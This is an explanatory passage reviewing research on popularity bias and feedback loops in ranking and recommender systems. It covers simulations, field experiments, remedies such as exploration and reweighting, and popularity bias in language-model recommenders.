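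Suppose users inspect only two of 100 items, α is 0.5, and the second-best item is the most popular, with the best item just behind it. The second-best item appears with a weaker one in 10.1% of visits and wins them all. The best item appears with a weaker one in 7.1% of visits and with the second-best in only 0.4%. It wins all of these, but the total of 7.5% is too low for it to catch up. Gaeta and colleagues found that wrong orders like this were common in simulations, even when all items started with equal counts.

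When α is above 1, a small K is enough for a catalogue of any size, and the K required falls to two as α rises. If α is 3 in the same example, the two leaders appear together in 61% of visits. The best item then wins 63% of visits against 37% for the second-best, so it takes the lead. Once in first place, it wins 98% of visits, leaving 2% for the other 99 items. A service that wants the right order without a near-monopoly has to use a lower α, and then depends on its users comparing enough items.

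Users who take the top item without comparing it to others can undo other people's careful comparisons. With 100 items, an α of 0 and a K of 2, the second-best item can keep first place even if only about 0.02% of users do this. If everyone else inspects ten items, the threshold rises to about 0.9%. When the system favours popular items and at least half of users take the top one, no K can guarantee the correct order, because the leader gets at least as many picks as the best item even if all the other users find the best item.

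### Why the two models seem to disagree

In the model of Nematzadeh and colleagues, popularity is most useful at an α of about 1, yet Gaeta and colleagues include that value in their harmful range. Nematzadeh's group measures success by the average quality of what users pick, while Gaeta's group requires the popularity and quality rankings to match completely.

In the example with an α of 0.5, putting the second-best item first moves about 3% of all picks to it from the best item. If the 100 items are evenly spaced in quality from 0 to 1, this lowers the average quality of the items picked by only about 0.0003. The mistake matters a great deal to whoever made the best item but very little to users, though it could matter more to users if the best item were far better than the second-best. Gaeta's model doesn't include the size of that gap, so even an outstanding item could stay in second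 place.

The effect of concentrating attention at the top also depends on whether users compare the items there. In Nematzadeh's model, people who go by popularity do not compare items, so a high α harms quality by giving an early leader more of their picks, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. In Gaeta's model, everyone compares items, so a high α helps by putting the leading ones side by side in front of people who can tell which is better.

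If K is 1, quality has no influence in Gaeta's model. Many Music Lab visitors tried at most one song, although a real listener can still decline to download a bad one. *Trial-Offer Markets with Continuation* (2016) extends a model of the Music Lab by letting people sample several products before they buy. This change usually helped popularity ranking more than it helped rankings that used quality directly, unless people's chance of continuing depended too strongly on quality.

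### Ranking by estimated quality

One remedy is to stop sorting by the count. Van Hentenryck and colleagues start from Krumme and colleagues' two-step model of the Music Lab. Here an item's quality, q, is the share of people who buy it after trying it. The chance that the next purchase is item i is proportional to

vᵢ × (Aᵢ + dᵢ) × qᵢ,

where v is the visibility of its place, A is its initial appeal and d is its number of purchases so far. If the order of the list stays fixed, the item with the largest v × q eventually takes the whole market.

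Suppose first place has a visibility of 0.8 and second place 0.4, and two items have qualities of 0.5 and 0.3. If the weaker item is first, its v × q is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, compared with 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the better one, so the weaker item can stay ahead. If the service sorts by quality, the products are 0.40 for the better item and 0.12 for the weaker one. The better item then eventually wins, however many purchases the weaker one starts with. Once it leads in purchases, the visible counts favour it as well as its position.

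The researchers ran 400 simulations, each with 50 songs and 20,000 trials. When they sorted by quality and showed download counts, the best song always got the most downloads, even if the worst songs had the most appealing titles. Sorting by popularity produced fewer downloads overall and made the winner much less predictable. In their science-story experiment, Abeliuk and colleagues tested much the same remedy on real readers by sorting stories by conversion rate.

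A monopoly for the best item is predictable, but many shops would not want one. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) shows that weakening the influence of popularity can prevent it. If people respond to the square root of an item's market share, a fixed list has a single stable outcome. Ignoring initial appeal, the two items with products of 0.40 and 0.12 would then settle at about 92% and 8% of the market.

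These results assume that the service knows each item's quality. In the two-step model, it can estimate quality by dividing purchases by trials, because popularity affects only what people try. The estimate becomes unreliable if popularity also affects whether they then buy it. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking with Popularity Bias*, prove that the effects of quality and popularity can be impossible to separate. In their model, an item's attraction is its quality plus a popularity boost that grows with each selection up to a ceiling. Once the boosts reach their ceilings, an item with a quality of 0.3 and a boost of 0.7 attracts people exactly as much as one with a quality of 0.1 and a boost of 0.9, so the service cannot learn from further clicks which is better.

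The influences of quality and popularity can be separated if users differ enough in how they respond to each. Under this condition, Tennenholtz and colleagues give an algorithm that is designed to show items whose quality is uncertain, and its average loss per user shrinks towards zero over time. In their simulations, ranking by popularity alone sometimes settled on good items and sometimes on bad ones, depending on early luck.

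### Placing unseen items at random

Ranking by quality does not help an item that nobody has tried. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) studied this problem for search engines in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*. Their simulated community has 10,000 web pages on one topic and 1,000 visits a day. Pages last 1.5 years on average, and a new page of equal quality replaces each one that disappears. Visits to the page at rank r are proportional to 1/r^1.5, so the page in last place gets a visit about once every seven years. Most pages stuck there would disappear before anyone found them.

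The proposed remedy is to pool all pages that no monitored user has visited and shuffle them. The search engine then fills each place on the results page from this pool with a small probability, and otherwise from the usual popularity list. Pandey and colleagues recommend a probability of 10%, starting from first or second place. Starting from second place leaves the top result unchanged, which matters when people are searching for one particular page.

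The measure of success was the average quality of the pages people clicked on over a long period, which reflects both the benefit of finding good new pages and the harm of showing bad ones. The 10% rule improved average quality in most of the simulated communities. It worked better than moving pages at random whether or not anyone had seen them. The gain was larger when pages lasted longer, because fewer new pages then competed for the random places. When the average page got 1,000 visits a day, ranking by popularity alone was enough to bring up the good pages.

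A small live test also supports giving new items more exposure. For 45 days, 962 volunteers used a website of several thousand jokes and quotations. One group saw them ranked by popularity, while the other had new ones inserted just below 20th place. The share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in the second group. The test did not evaluate random placement, because the new items always went to the same part of the list.

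*The role of luck in the success of social media influencers* also finds, in a simulation of social media, that giving little-known creators slightly more visibility improves the better creators' chances of a fair result and slightly disadvantages the worst.

Reserving a few places for unseen items is different from weakening the whole ranking. Lowering α in Gaeta's model gives every weak item more exposure, including items many people have already seen and rejected, and this can help a wrong order at the top persist. The rule from Pandey and colleagues keeps the established pages in order and uses its random places only for pages the search engine has no data on. Gaeta's model has a fixed catalogue, so it cannot show how much new items would gain.

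### When people disagree about quality

Both main models assume that everyone would rank the items the same way if they knew them all. This is plausible for some products, such as a battery that lasts longer than its rivals, but not for most music.

In a small extension with ten items, Gaeta and colleagues dropped the assumption that all users agree on quality. They divided users into two or three groups and gave each group its own random order of quality. Inspecting more items still reduced the number of popularity orders that could last, but more slowly than when everyone agreed. On average, users also got items they liked less, because no single order could suit all the groups.

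*Stability and Efficiency of Personalised Cultural Markets* (2023) compares simulated markets with shared and differing tastes. Once there were enough users, ranking by quality was the most efficient, followed by popularity and then random order. Results varied most between runs under popularity ranking. Accounting for differences in taste improved both popularity and quality ranking.

*The Benefits of Segmentation in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence* (Berbeglia, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck, 2015) extends the two-step model to several groups of customers and shows most clearly how much harm a shared list can do. Suppose half of a shop's customers like jazz and half like metal. Jazz fans buy a certain jazz album 80% of the time after trying it, and metal fans buy a certain metal album 70% of the time. Neither group ever buys the other group's album. Averaged over all customers, the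 jazz album's quality is 40% and the metal album's is 35%.

If the shop sorts by average quality and shows everyone the same purchase counts, the jazz album eventually takes the whole market, and 40% of trials end in a purchase. Metal fans try an album they never buy. If each group has its own list and sees only its own counts, both albums succeed, and 75% of trials end in a purchase. Berbeglia and colleagues prove that separate lists and counts can multiply purchases by up to the number of groups, so with two groups, purchases can at most double.

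They also simulated 50 products and two groups with opposite tastes. When attractive-looking products were usually good, separate lists with separate counts produced almost twice as many purchases as a shared list with shared counts. When attractive-looking products were usually bad, the shared list did better with its counts hidden.

These simulations sorted products by known quality. The same conflict between groups would arise in a popularity ranking, and which group's favourite took the lead could also depend on who arrived first, as it did in the quiz markets of Bohren and colleagues.

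Separate lists require the shop to know which group each customer belongs to, and each group's counts grow more slowly than a shared count would. In one simulation where the groups' tastes were unrelated rather than opposite, the shared list produced more sales at first, but the separate lists later overtook it.

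## Retrained recommenders: simulations of the loop over time

Personalised recommenders give each user a different list, so no single item has to lead for everyone, which should weaken entrenchment. But they learn from the same kind of records as a popularity list, and their suggestions help produce those records.

Retraining a popularity ranking only means counting again, but a personalised model has to relearn how each user relates to each item. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), for example, is a form of matrix factorisation that repeatedly takes one item a user has chosen and one the user hasn't, then adjusts its scores to put the first above the second. In one pass through the data, an item with 1,000 purchases gets about 100 times as many of these upward adjustments as an item with ten. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025)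 also describes popular items getting more updates and so more weight. If the service never showed a user an item, the model still treats it as one the user hasn't chosen, and may lower its score. The next lists then leave it out again, so the next round of training has no new evidence about it.

The ranking also depends on how far back the purchase counts go. Suppose an old favourite has 12,000 purchases and sells 200 copies a month, while a newcomer sells 500. The newcomer needs 40 months to catch up on a cumulative count, but leads after one month if only the latest month counts. However, a recent count can't undo a lead that exposure keeps renewing, as with the two equally liked films. RecentPop's better predictions on MovieLens therefore don't show that a one-month window weakens the loop.

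### More alike, but no better off

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a pure popularity list alongside more elaborate recommenders. Each simulated community has 100 users. Ten new items arrive in every round, and each user picks one item per round, never the same one twice. Every item has a fixed utility for every user, a number between 0 and 1 for how much that user would benefit from it. Users know about 98% of this utility in advance, and they pick the item with the largest value of

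known utility × rank^(−0.8).

A user will therefore pick the item in tenth place over the item in first place only if it is worth more than 6.3 times as much to them.

The popularity list ranks items by all their past interactions. Chaney and colleagues chose this version because it is the simplest, and note that counting only recent interactions, or gradually discounting old ones, keeps a list from stagnating. They compared it with matrix factorisation, content filtering (which matches items' attributes to a user's tastes) and social filtering (which uses the choices of a user's contacts). As reference points, they also included a random order and an "ideal" order that sorts items by their true utility to each user.

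To measure how alike two users have become, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both have picked by the number that either has picked. If two users have each picked 20 items and have 10 in common, the index is 10/30, or about 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the index the same two users would have had under the ideal order.

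When the simulation trained each recommender only once, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back to the ideal level. When it retrained them every round, all except the random order made users more similar than their tastes justified, and the excess grew with each cycle. Among randomly paired users, the popularity list had the largest effect, followed by matrix factorisation and social filtering at about the same level, and finally content filtering.

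The random pairs are the right comparison for a popularity list. The researchers also paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender, but that pairing is arbitrary for a popularity list because it treats all users as identical.

The extra similarity between users brought no matching gain in utility. Under every recommender, the users who lost the most utility relative to the ideal order tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation produced more inequality between items, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

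The single-training runs began with 50 rounds in which users saw only new items in random order, while the retraining runs began with ten. Some of the extra similarity in the retraining runs may therefore come from starting with less uninfluenced data. The simulation also gives recommendations little chance to be useful, since users already know nearly everything about their own utility. A popularity list can do little here except move items up or down the page, whereas in the model of Nematzadeh and colleagues it could help by passing on what earlier users had judged to be good.

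### Twenty rounds on MovieLens

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started their simulation from the million real ratings in MovieLens-1M. They compared a popularity list, BPR and a neighbourhood method based on similar users. In each of 20 rounds, the recommender learned from 80% of the data and gave every user a list. The simulated user then accepted a film with a probability that fell exponentially with its rank in the list. The simulation calculated a star rating for the accepted film from the user's and the film's average ratings, and added it to the data for the next round.

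The average popularity of the recommended films rose over successive rounds for all three recommenders. The rise was steepest for BPR, which started with fairly varied recommendations but soon covered much less of the catalogue. Mansoury and colleagues did not find out why the recommenders differed. A personalised model can evidently drift towards popular items faster than a popularity list, which starts with the most popular films and so has less scope to increase its average popularity.

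They also give a short derivation. Let P be the average popularity of the films in the data, and suppose the recommended films are more popular than that by θ. Adding K accepted recommendations to D existing ratings changes the average to

P + K × θ / (D + K).

If each of the 6,040 users accepts one film and the recommended films have 1,000 more ratings than average, one round raises the average by about 6. The derivation assumes that θ is positive, and as long as it is, the popularity of the data must rise. This doesn't prove that the recommendations themselves must keep getting more popular, because θ could shrink as the data's popularity rises.

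The simulated users have no tastes that could slow the drift. They find films only through the recommendations, and whether they accept one depends only on its rank. The results are therefore best read as showing what happens when people take whatever is near the top.

Within these limits, the simulation shows how a majority can come to dominate the records. Men had supplied about 75% of the original ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the mix of genres in women's profiles moved towards that of the whole original population and changed more than the mix in men's profiles. Mansoury and colleagues stress that this was a change in the system's record of people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves, but the recommender learns only from that record.

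Causes other than the feedback loop can produce a similar drift. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) summarises a simulation that compared four possible sources of popularity bias, in which unequal audience sizes and the model's own bias contributed more than the position effect and the feedback loop.

### Two years of monthly retraining

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who sometimes choose for themselves. Its Amazon data cover 1,021 people's purchases of 1,448 items, which seem to be types of product, such as coffee or electrical outlets. Its data from the music site Last.fm cover the listening histories of 366 people across 9,254 artists. Unlike star ratings, both datasets record repeat purchases or plays.

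The researchers set up each model with the first six months of real data. They then simulated 24 months, with every user buying or playing as many items each day as the real person had. The adoption rate, between 0 and 1, was the chance that a user picked from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise, the user picked from a separate set of items they were assumed to know about. The researchers retrained eight personalised models every month, using all the data so far in the first year and mostly the latest twelve months after that. They ran each combination five times.

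On Amazon, total purchases generally became more concentrated as adoption rose. SpectralCF, a model based on broad patterns in the network of users and items, produced the largest change. At the end of the two years, the Gini coefficient across items was 0.71 at an adoption rate of 0 and 0.95 at a rate of 1. Between rates of 0.2 and 0.8, purchases of coffee, the most popular item in one illustration, rose by 36%, while those of electrical outlets fell by 86%.

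DCN-V2 and BPR also concentrated purchases sharply. These three models had recommended the smallest part of the catalogue before the simulated loop began, as the researchers' initial tests on Amazon show:

| Model | Share of catalogue recommended | NDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SpectralCF | 1.7% | 0.20 |
| DCN-V2 | 4.1% | 0.17 |
| BPR | 7.5% | 0.25 |
| NGCF | 39.0% | 0.23 |
| NeuMF | 40.5% | 0.30 |
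| DeepFM | 56.1% | 0.11 |
| ItemKNN | 60.6% | 0.12 |
| SGL | 70.5% | 0.36 |

SpectralCF recommended only about 25 different items across all users. Much of its later concentration may therefore come from a narrow starting model, with retraining adding to it. SGL was the most accurate model and also covered the most items, so accuracy did not require narrow lists.

Changes on Last.fm were mild. The leading artists gained plays mainly from people who already listened to them. ItemKNN, a neighbourhood method based on similar items, moved some attention to less popular artists and brought them new listeners. Overlap between users rose by at most 15%, but on Amazon it more than doubled under the three models with the narrowest lists.

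Barlacchi and colleagues did not include a pure popularity list, but its effect at full adoption is roughly predictable. Everyone would choose from the same 20 items, so no other item could gain a purchase and the 20 would never change. The Gini coefficient for the new purchases would be at least 1 − 20/1,448, or about 0.986. At lower adoption rates, the result would depend on which items people found for themselves, so predicting it would require running the simulation.

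### How much the recommender added

Runs with an adoption rate of 0 seem to show a market without recommendations, but they contain a popularity loop of their own. When simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider come from the current month's most popular. Another 40% are items they have bought often, and 20% are random items they have never bought. Within this set, leaving aside a small bonus for rare items and some random noise, the chance of picking an item is proportional to

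(1 + s)^(G/τ),

where s is the item's total purchases so far, G is the Gini coefficient of the user's own purchases and τ is how much the user explores. If G is 0.5 and τ is 1, an item with 1,000 purchases is about 9.5 times as likely to be the user's choice as an item with ten. If G is 0.8, it is about 37 times as likely. As a user's purchases become more concentrated, popular items attract that user more strongly, with no recommender involved.

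The rise from 0.71 to 0.95 therefore measures the effect of replacing this kind of choice with SpectralCF. If popularity influences real shoppers less than the simulated ones, 0.71 is too high a starting point and the recommender's effect is larger than it appears. If it influences them more, the effect is smaller.

Barlacchi and colleagues assessed individual diversity by measuring how unevenly each user's purchases were spread over the items that user had bought. This unevenness grew over the two years at every adoption rate, including 0, when nobody followed the recommender, and the curves had similar shapes at all rates. The recommender therefore cannot be the main cause of the growth, although Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

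Part of the trend may be arithmetic, because a shopper's Gini coefficient can rise even when her habits don't change. Suppose she buys coffee and one new kind of product every month. After two months, she has bought coffee twice and two other products once each, and her coefficient is 0.17. After twelve months, she has bought coffee twelve times and twelve other products once each, and her coefficient is 0.42.

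Comparing different adoption rates in the same month shows the recommender's contribution. On Last.fm, users who relied more on recommendations still had more evenly spread listening at the end of the two years. On Amazon, the difference was small and varied between models. An earlier version of the work, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), had reported that the loop increases individual diversity. The 2026 paper calls such increases illusory. That is too strong, because although diversity fell over time, on Last.fm it stayed higher than it would have been if users had ignored the recommender.

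Listening can become more even without users exploring new artists. Under SpectralCF, little-known artists on Last.fm gained almost no new listeners, so users were mainly dividing their plays more evenly among artists they already knew.

The evidence that recommenders concentrate total demand is stronger, at least for Amazon. Concentration there grew faster at first when adoption was higher, and the gap in concentration between adoption rates remained at the end. Growth later slowed, which Barlacchi and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the system was levelling off. The change in the training data after the first year may also have contributed to the slowdown.

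### Two weeks in a real shop

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analysed a randomised experiment on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. For two weeks in August 2013, 10% of visitors saw products that people who viewed the current item had also viewed, and another 10% saw products that people who bought it had also bought. The rest saw no recommendations. The data cover 1.1 million visitors and 82,290 products.

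Both kinds of recommendation made total purchases more concentrated, and purchase-based recommendations had the larger effect. With them, the best-selling subcategory took 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% without recommendations, and the top five took 14.5% instead of 10.0%. The effect varied widely between departments. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.68 to 0.80 in home and pet products but didn't change in clothing.

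Individual shoppers' purchases did not become consistently more or less varied. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* had shown in a model how individual and total diversity can move in opposite directions. Suppose four shoppers buy four packets each, one buying only coffee, one only tea, one only rice and one only soap. If a recommender leads the tea, rice and soap buyers to replace half of their packets with coffee, each of them buys two products instead of one, but coffee's share of all sales rises from 25% to 62.5%.

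Buyers who saw purchase-based recommendations bought about 5% more items. Sales rose for products at all levels of popularity, but they rose more for popular products, so the share going to less popular ones shrank. Whether a niche producer benefits depends on whether sales or share matters more to the business.

This is good evidence that showing recommendations can concentrate sales, but weak evidence about the effects of years of retraining. The retailer retrained its recommenders every three days, so the two-week experiment covered only a few cycles. The recommenders also learned from data for the whole site. About four in five visitors in the experiment saw no recommendations, so most of the new data would have come from people the recommenders had not influenced. A service that shows recommendations to everyone has no such data.

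No group in the experiment saw a bestseller list. Lee and Hosanagar considered this comparison unrealistic because a list of the shop's overall bestsellers would be irrelevant to someone looking at a particular product.

Recommendations may influence even the choices people make outside them. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, reports a field experiment on Spotify in which personalised recommendations also seemed to affect listening in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed. A service that treats searches and browsing as evidence of taste alone could therefore carry some of its own influence into the next model.

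### Removing the recommender from old ratings

If a service never kept a control group, researchers might try to subtract the recommender's influence afterwards. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried this with only a table of users' ratings, with no dates and no record of what anyone had seen. They acknowledge that this is impossible without strong assumptions, since any rating could reflect either the user's own preference or the recommender's influence.

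They assume a recommender that scores items by their similarity to those a user has rated, and they treat each cycle's effect as weaker than the last. They then break the table into separate patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like science fiction. If a pattern's true strength is s, on a scale where s stays below 1, and α is the strength of the feedback, its observed strength is

s / (1 − α × s²).

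The loop magnifies strong patterns far more than weak ones. With α at 1, a pattern of strength 0.1 appears as 0.101, while one of strength 0.9 appears as about 4.7. Solving the equation for s gives an estimate of the pattern's strength before the recommender acted on it.

Sinha and colleagues used the estimates to calculate the share of ratings that a recommender seemed to have affected. The share was 4% to 5% for two sets of joke ratings collected without a recommender, 27% for Netflix and 28% to 38% for three MovieLens datasets. They expected the rise across the MovieLens datasets, which grew larger over the years as recommendations accumulated. But these datasets also differ in their numbers of users and films, and in how many patterns the researchers kept.

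Another of their checks compares the two original Music Lab experiments, which they scored at 11% and 15%. They mistakenly describe the first as having no download counts, when most of its visitors saw them. The order, layout and visitors also changed between the experiments, so the second's higher score does not show that the method can detect the effect of visible counts.

The method also cannot recover what an item's popularity would have been without the recommender. Before looking for patterns, it scales every item's ratings to the same overall size, assuming that the recommender has hardly changed that size. But for a popularity ranking, the extra ratings that the leading items gain from exposure are the main thing one would want to remove.

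### Changing what the next model learns

A more direct remedy is to collect better data while the service is running. Exploration means showing some items because the system is uncertain about them. The random places that Pandey and colleagues reserved for unseen web pages are a simple form of it. In a large catalogue, however, a little exploration yields very little data about each item. If a site fills one place on its page at random for 5% of 100,000 visitors, each of 1,000 items gets about five views. At one click for every five views, each item gets about one click, which is far too few to judge it by. Exploration therefore works better when it concentrates on promising items with little data.

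Inverse probability weighting, which Chen and colleagues used on their wine data, can also correct the data used for retraining. This method also needs some exploration, because an item that the service never shows has no clicks to weight. In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both raise utility and make users less alike. They also advise services to record what the recommender was doing when each user made a choice, which makes the weights much easier to calculate later.

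Decay reduces the weight of old interactions each time the model retrains. It has the same strengths and limits as a recent window, and also loses information about users who visit rarely.

In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) reviewed how well researchers have tested such remedies. They screened 347 papers for studies that had tested a remedy over several rounds of retraining or on live users, and only 24 qualified. Two of these were not about recommenders. Fourteen of the 24 used only simulations, seven used only live tests and three used both. Most of the remedies changed the training process, and five reweighted the data.

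Thirteen of the studies reported only performance, such as the share of recommendations that people clicked, and four reported only fairness, often as a Gini coefficient. The number that reported both is seven in the review's table but six in its abstract. Ten studies ran live tests, but at most three of them measured fairness on live users. A company can therefore find good evidence that a remedy keeps people clicking, but much less evidence that it lets new items compete.

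Short tests may also mislead. Stoecker and colleagues cite simulations in which a remedy worked at first and then failed after many rounds of retraining. They add that amplifying popularity can be useful when an item is popular because it is good, so a remedy that simply flattens the counts may remove information that users need. The studies do not all use the same simulator, which makes it hard to say which remedy works best.

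### Recommenders built on language models

A language model can recommend films without any click data from the service that uses it. It still has a source of popularity bias, because famous films appear more often in its training text, as *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) points out. But this popularity comes from outside the service, so the clicks a film gains this week from a good place on the page don't affect the model's recommendations until someone retrains the model or gives it the new data.

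Recent findings on the size of popularity bias in language models are mixed. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that unmodified language models often favour popular items less than traditional recommenders do, but may also amplify the bias. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found that the bias persists. It compared how often less popular items appeared among the models' correct and incorrect predictions, which shows whether the models handle such items worse, but not how often they would recommend them. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) calls research on the problem underdeveloped and existing remedies too simple, since many just reorder the results by item popularity.

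Newer simulations are designed to test the effects of repeated retraining, which none of these comparisons shows. *EchoTrace* (2026) divides a real record of users' activity into periods. In each period, it replaces a chosen fraction of the real interactions with items that a language-model recommender suggested, then retrains the system on the mixture. The language model can also write user profiles or add other material to the training data, so it can influence later recommendations even when users don't follow its suggestions. Because some real interactions remain in every period, *EchoTrace* doesn't assume, as the MovieLens simulation does, that all new data come from the recommender.

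*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) compares traditional recommenders, which score every item in the catalogue, with generative ones, which produce a code for the next item. It measures the variety of what users see and how far the model comes to rely on a few of its internal codes. Language models with invented personalities and memories simulate the users, which allows for richer behaviour than a rule based only on rank. But simulated users that learned about films from similar text may accept famous ones more readily than real people would, which would make the simulation overstate how quickly popular items take over.
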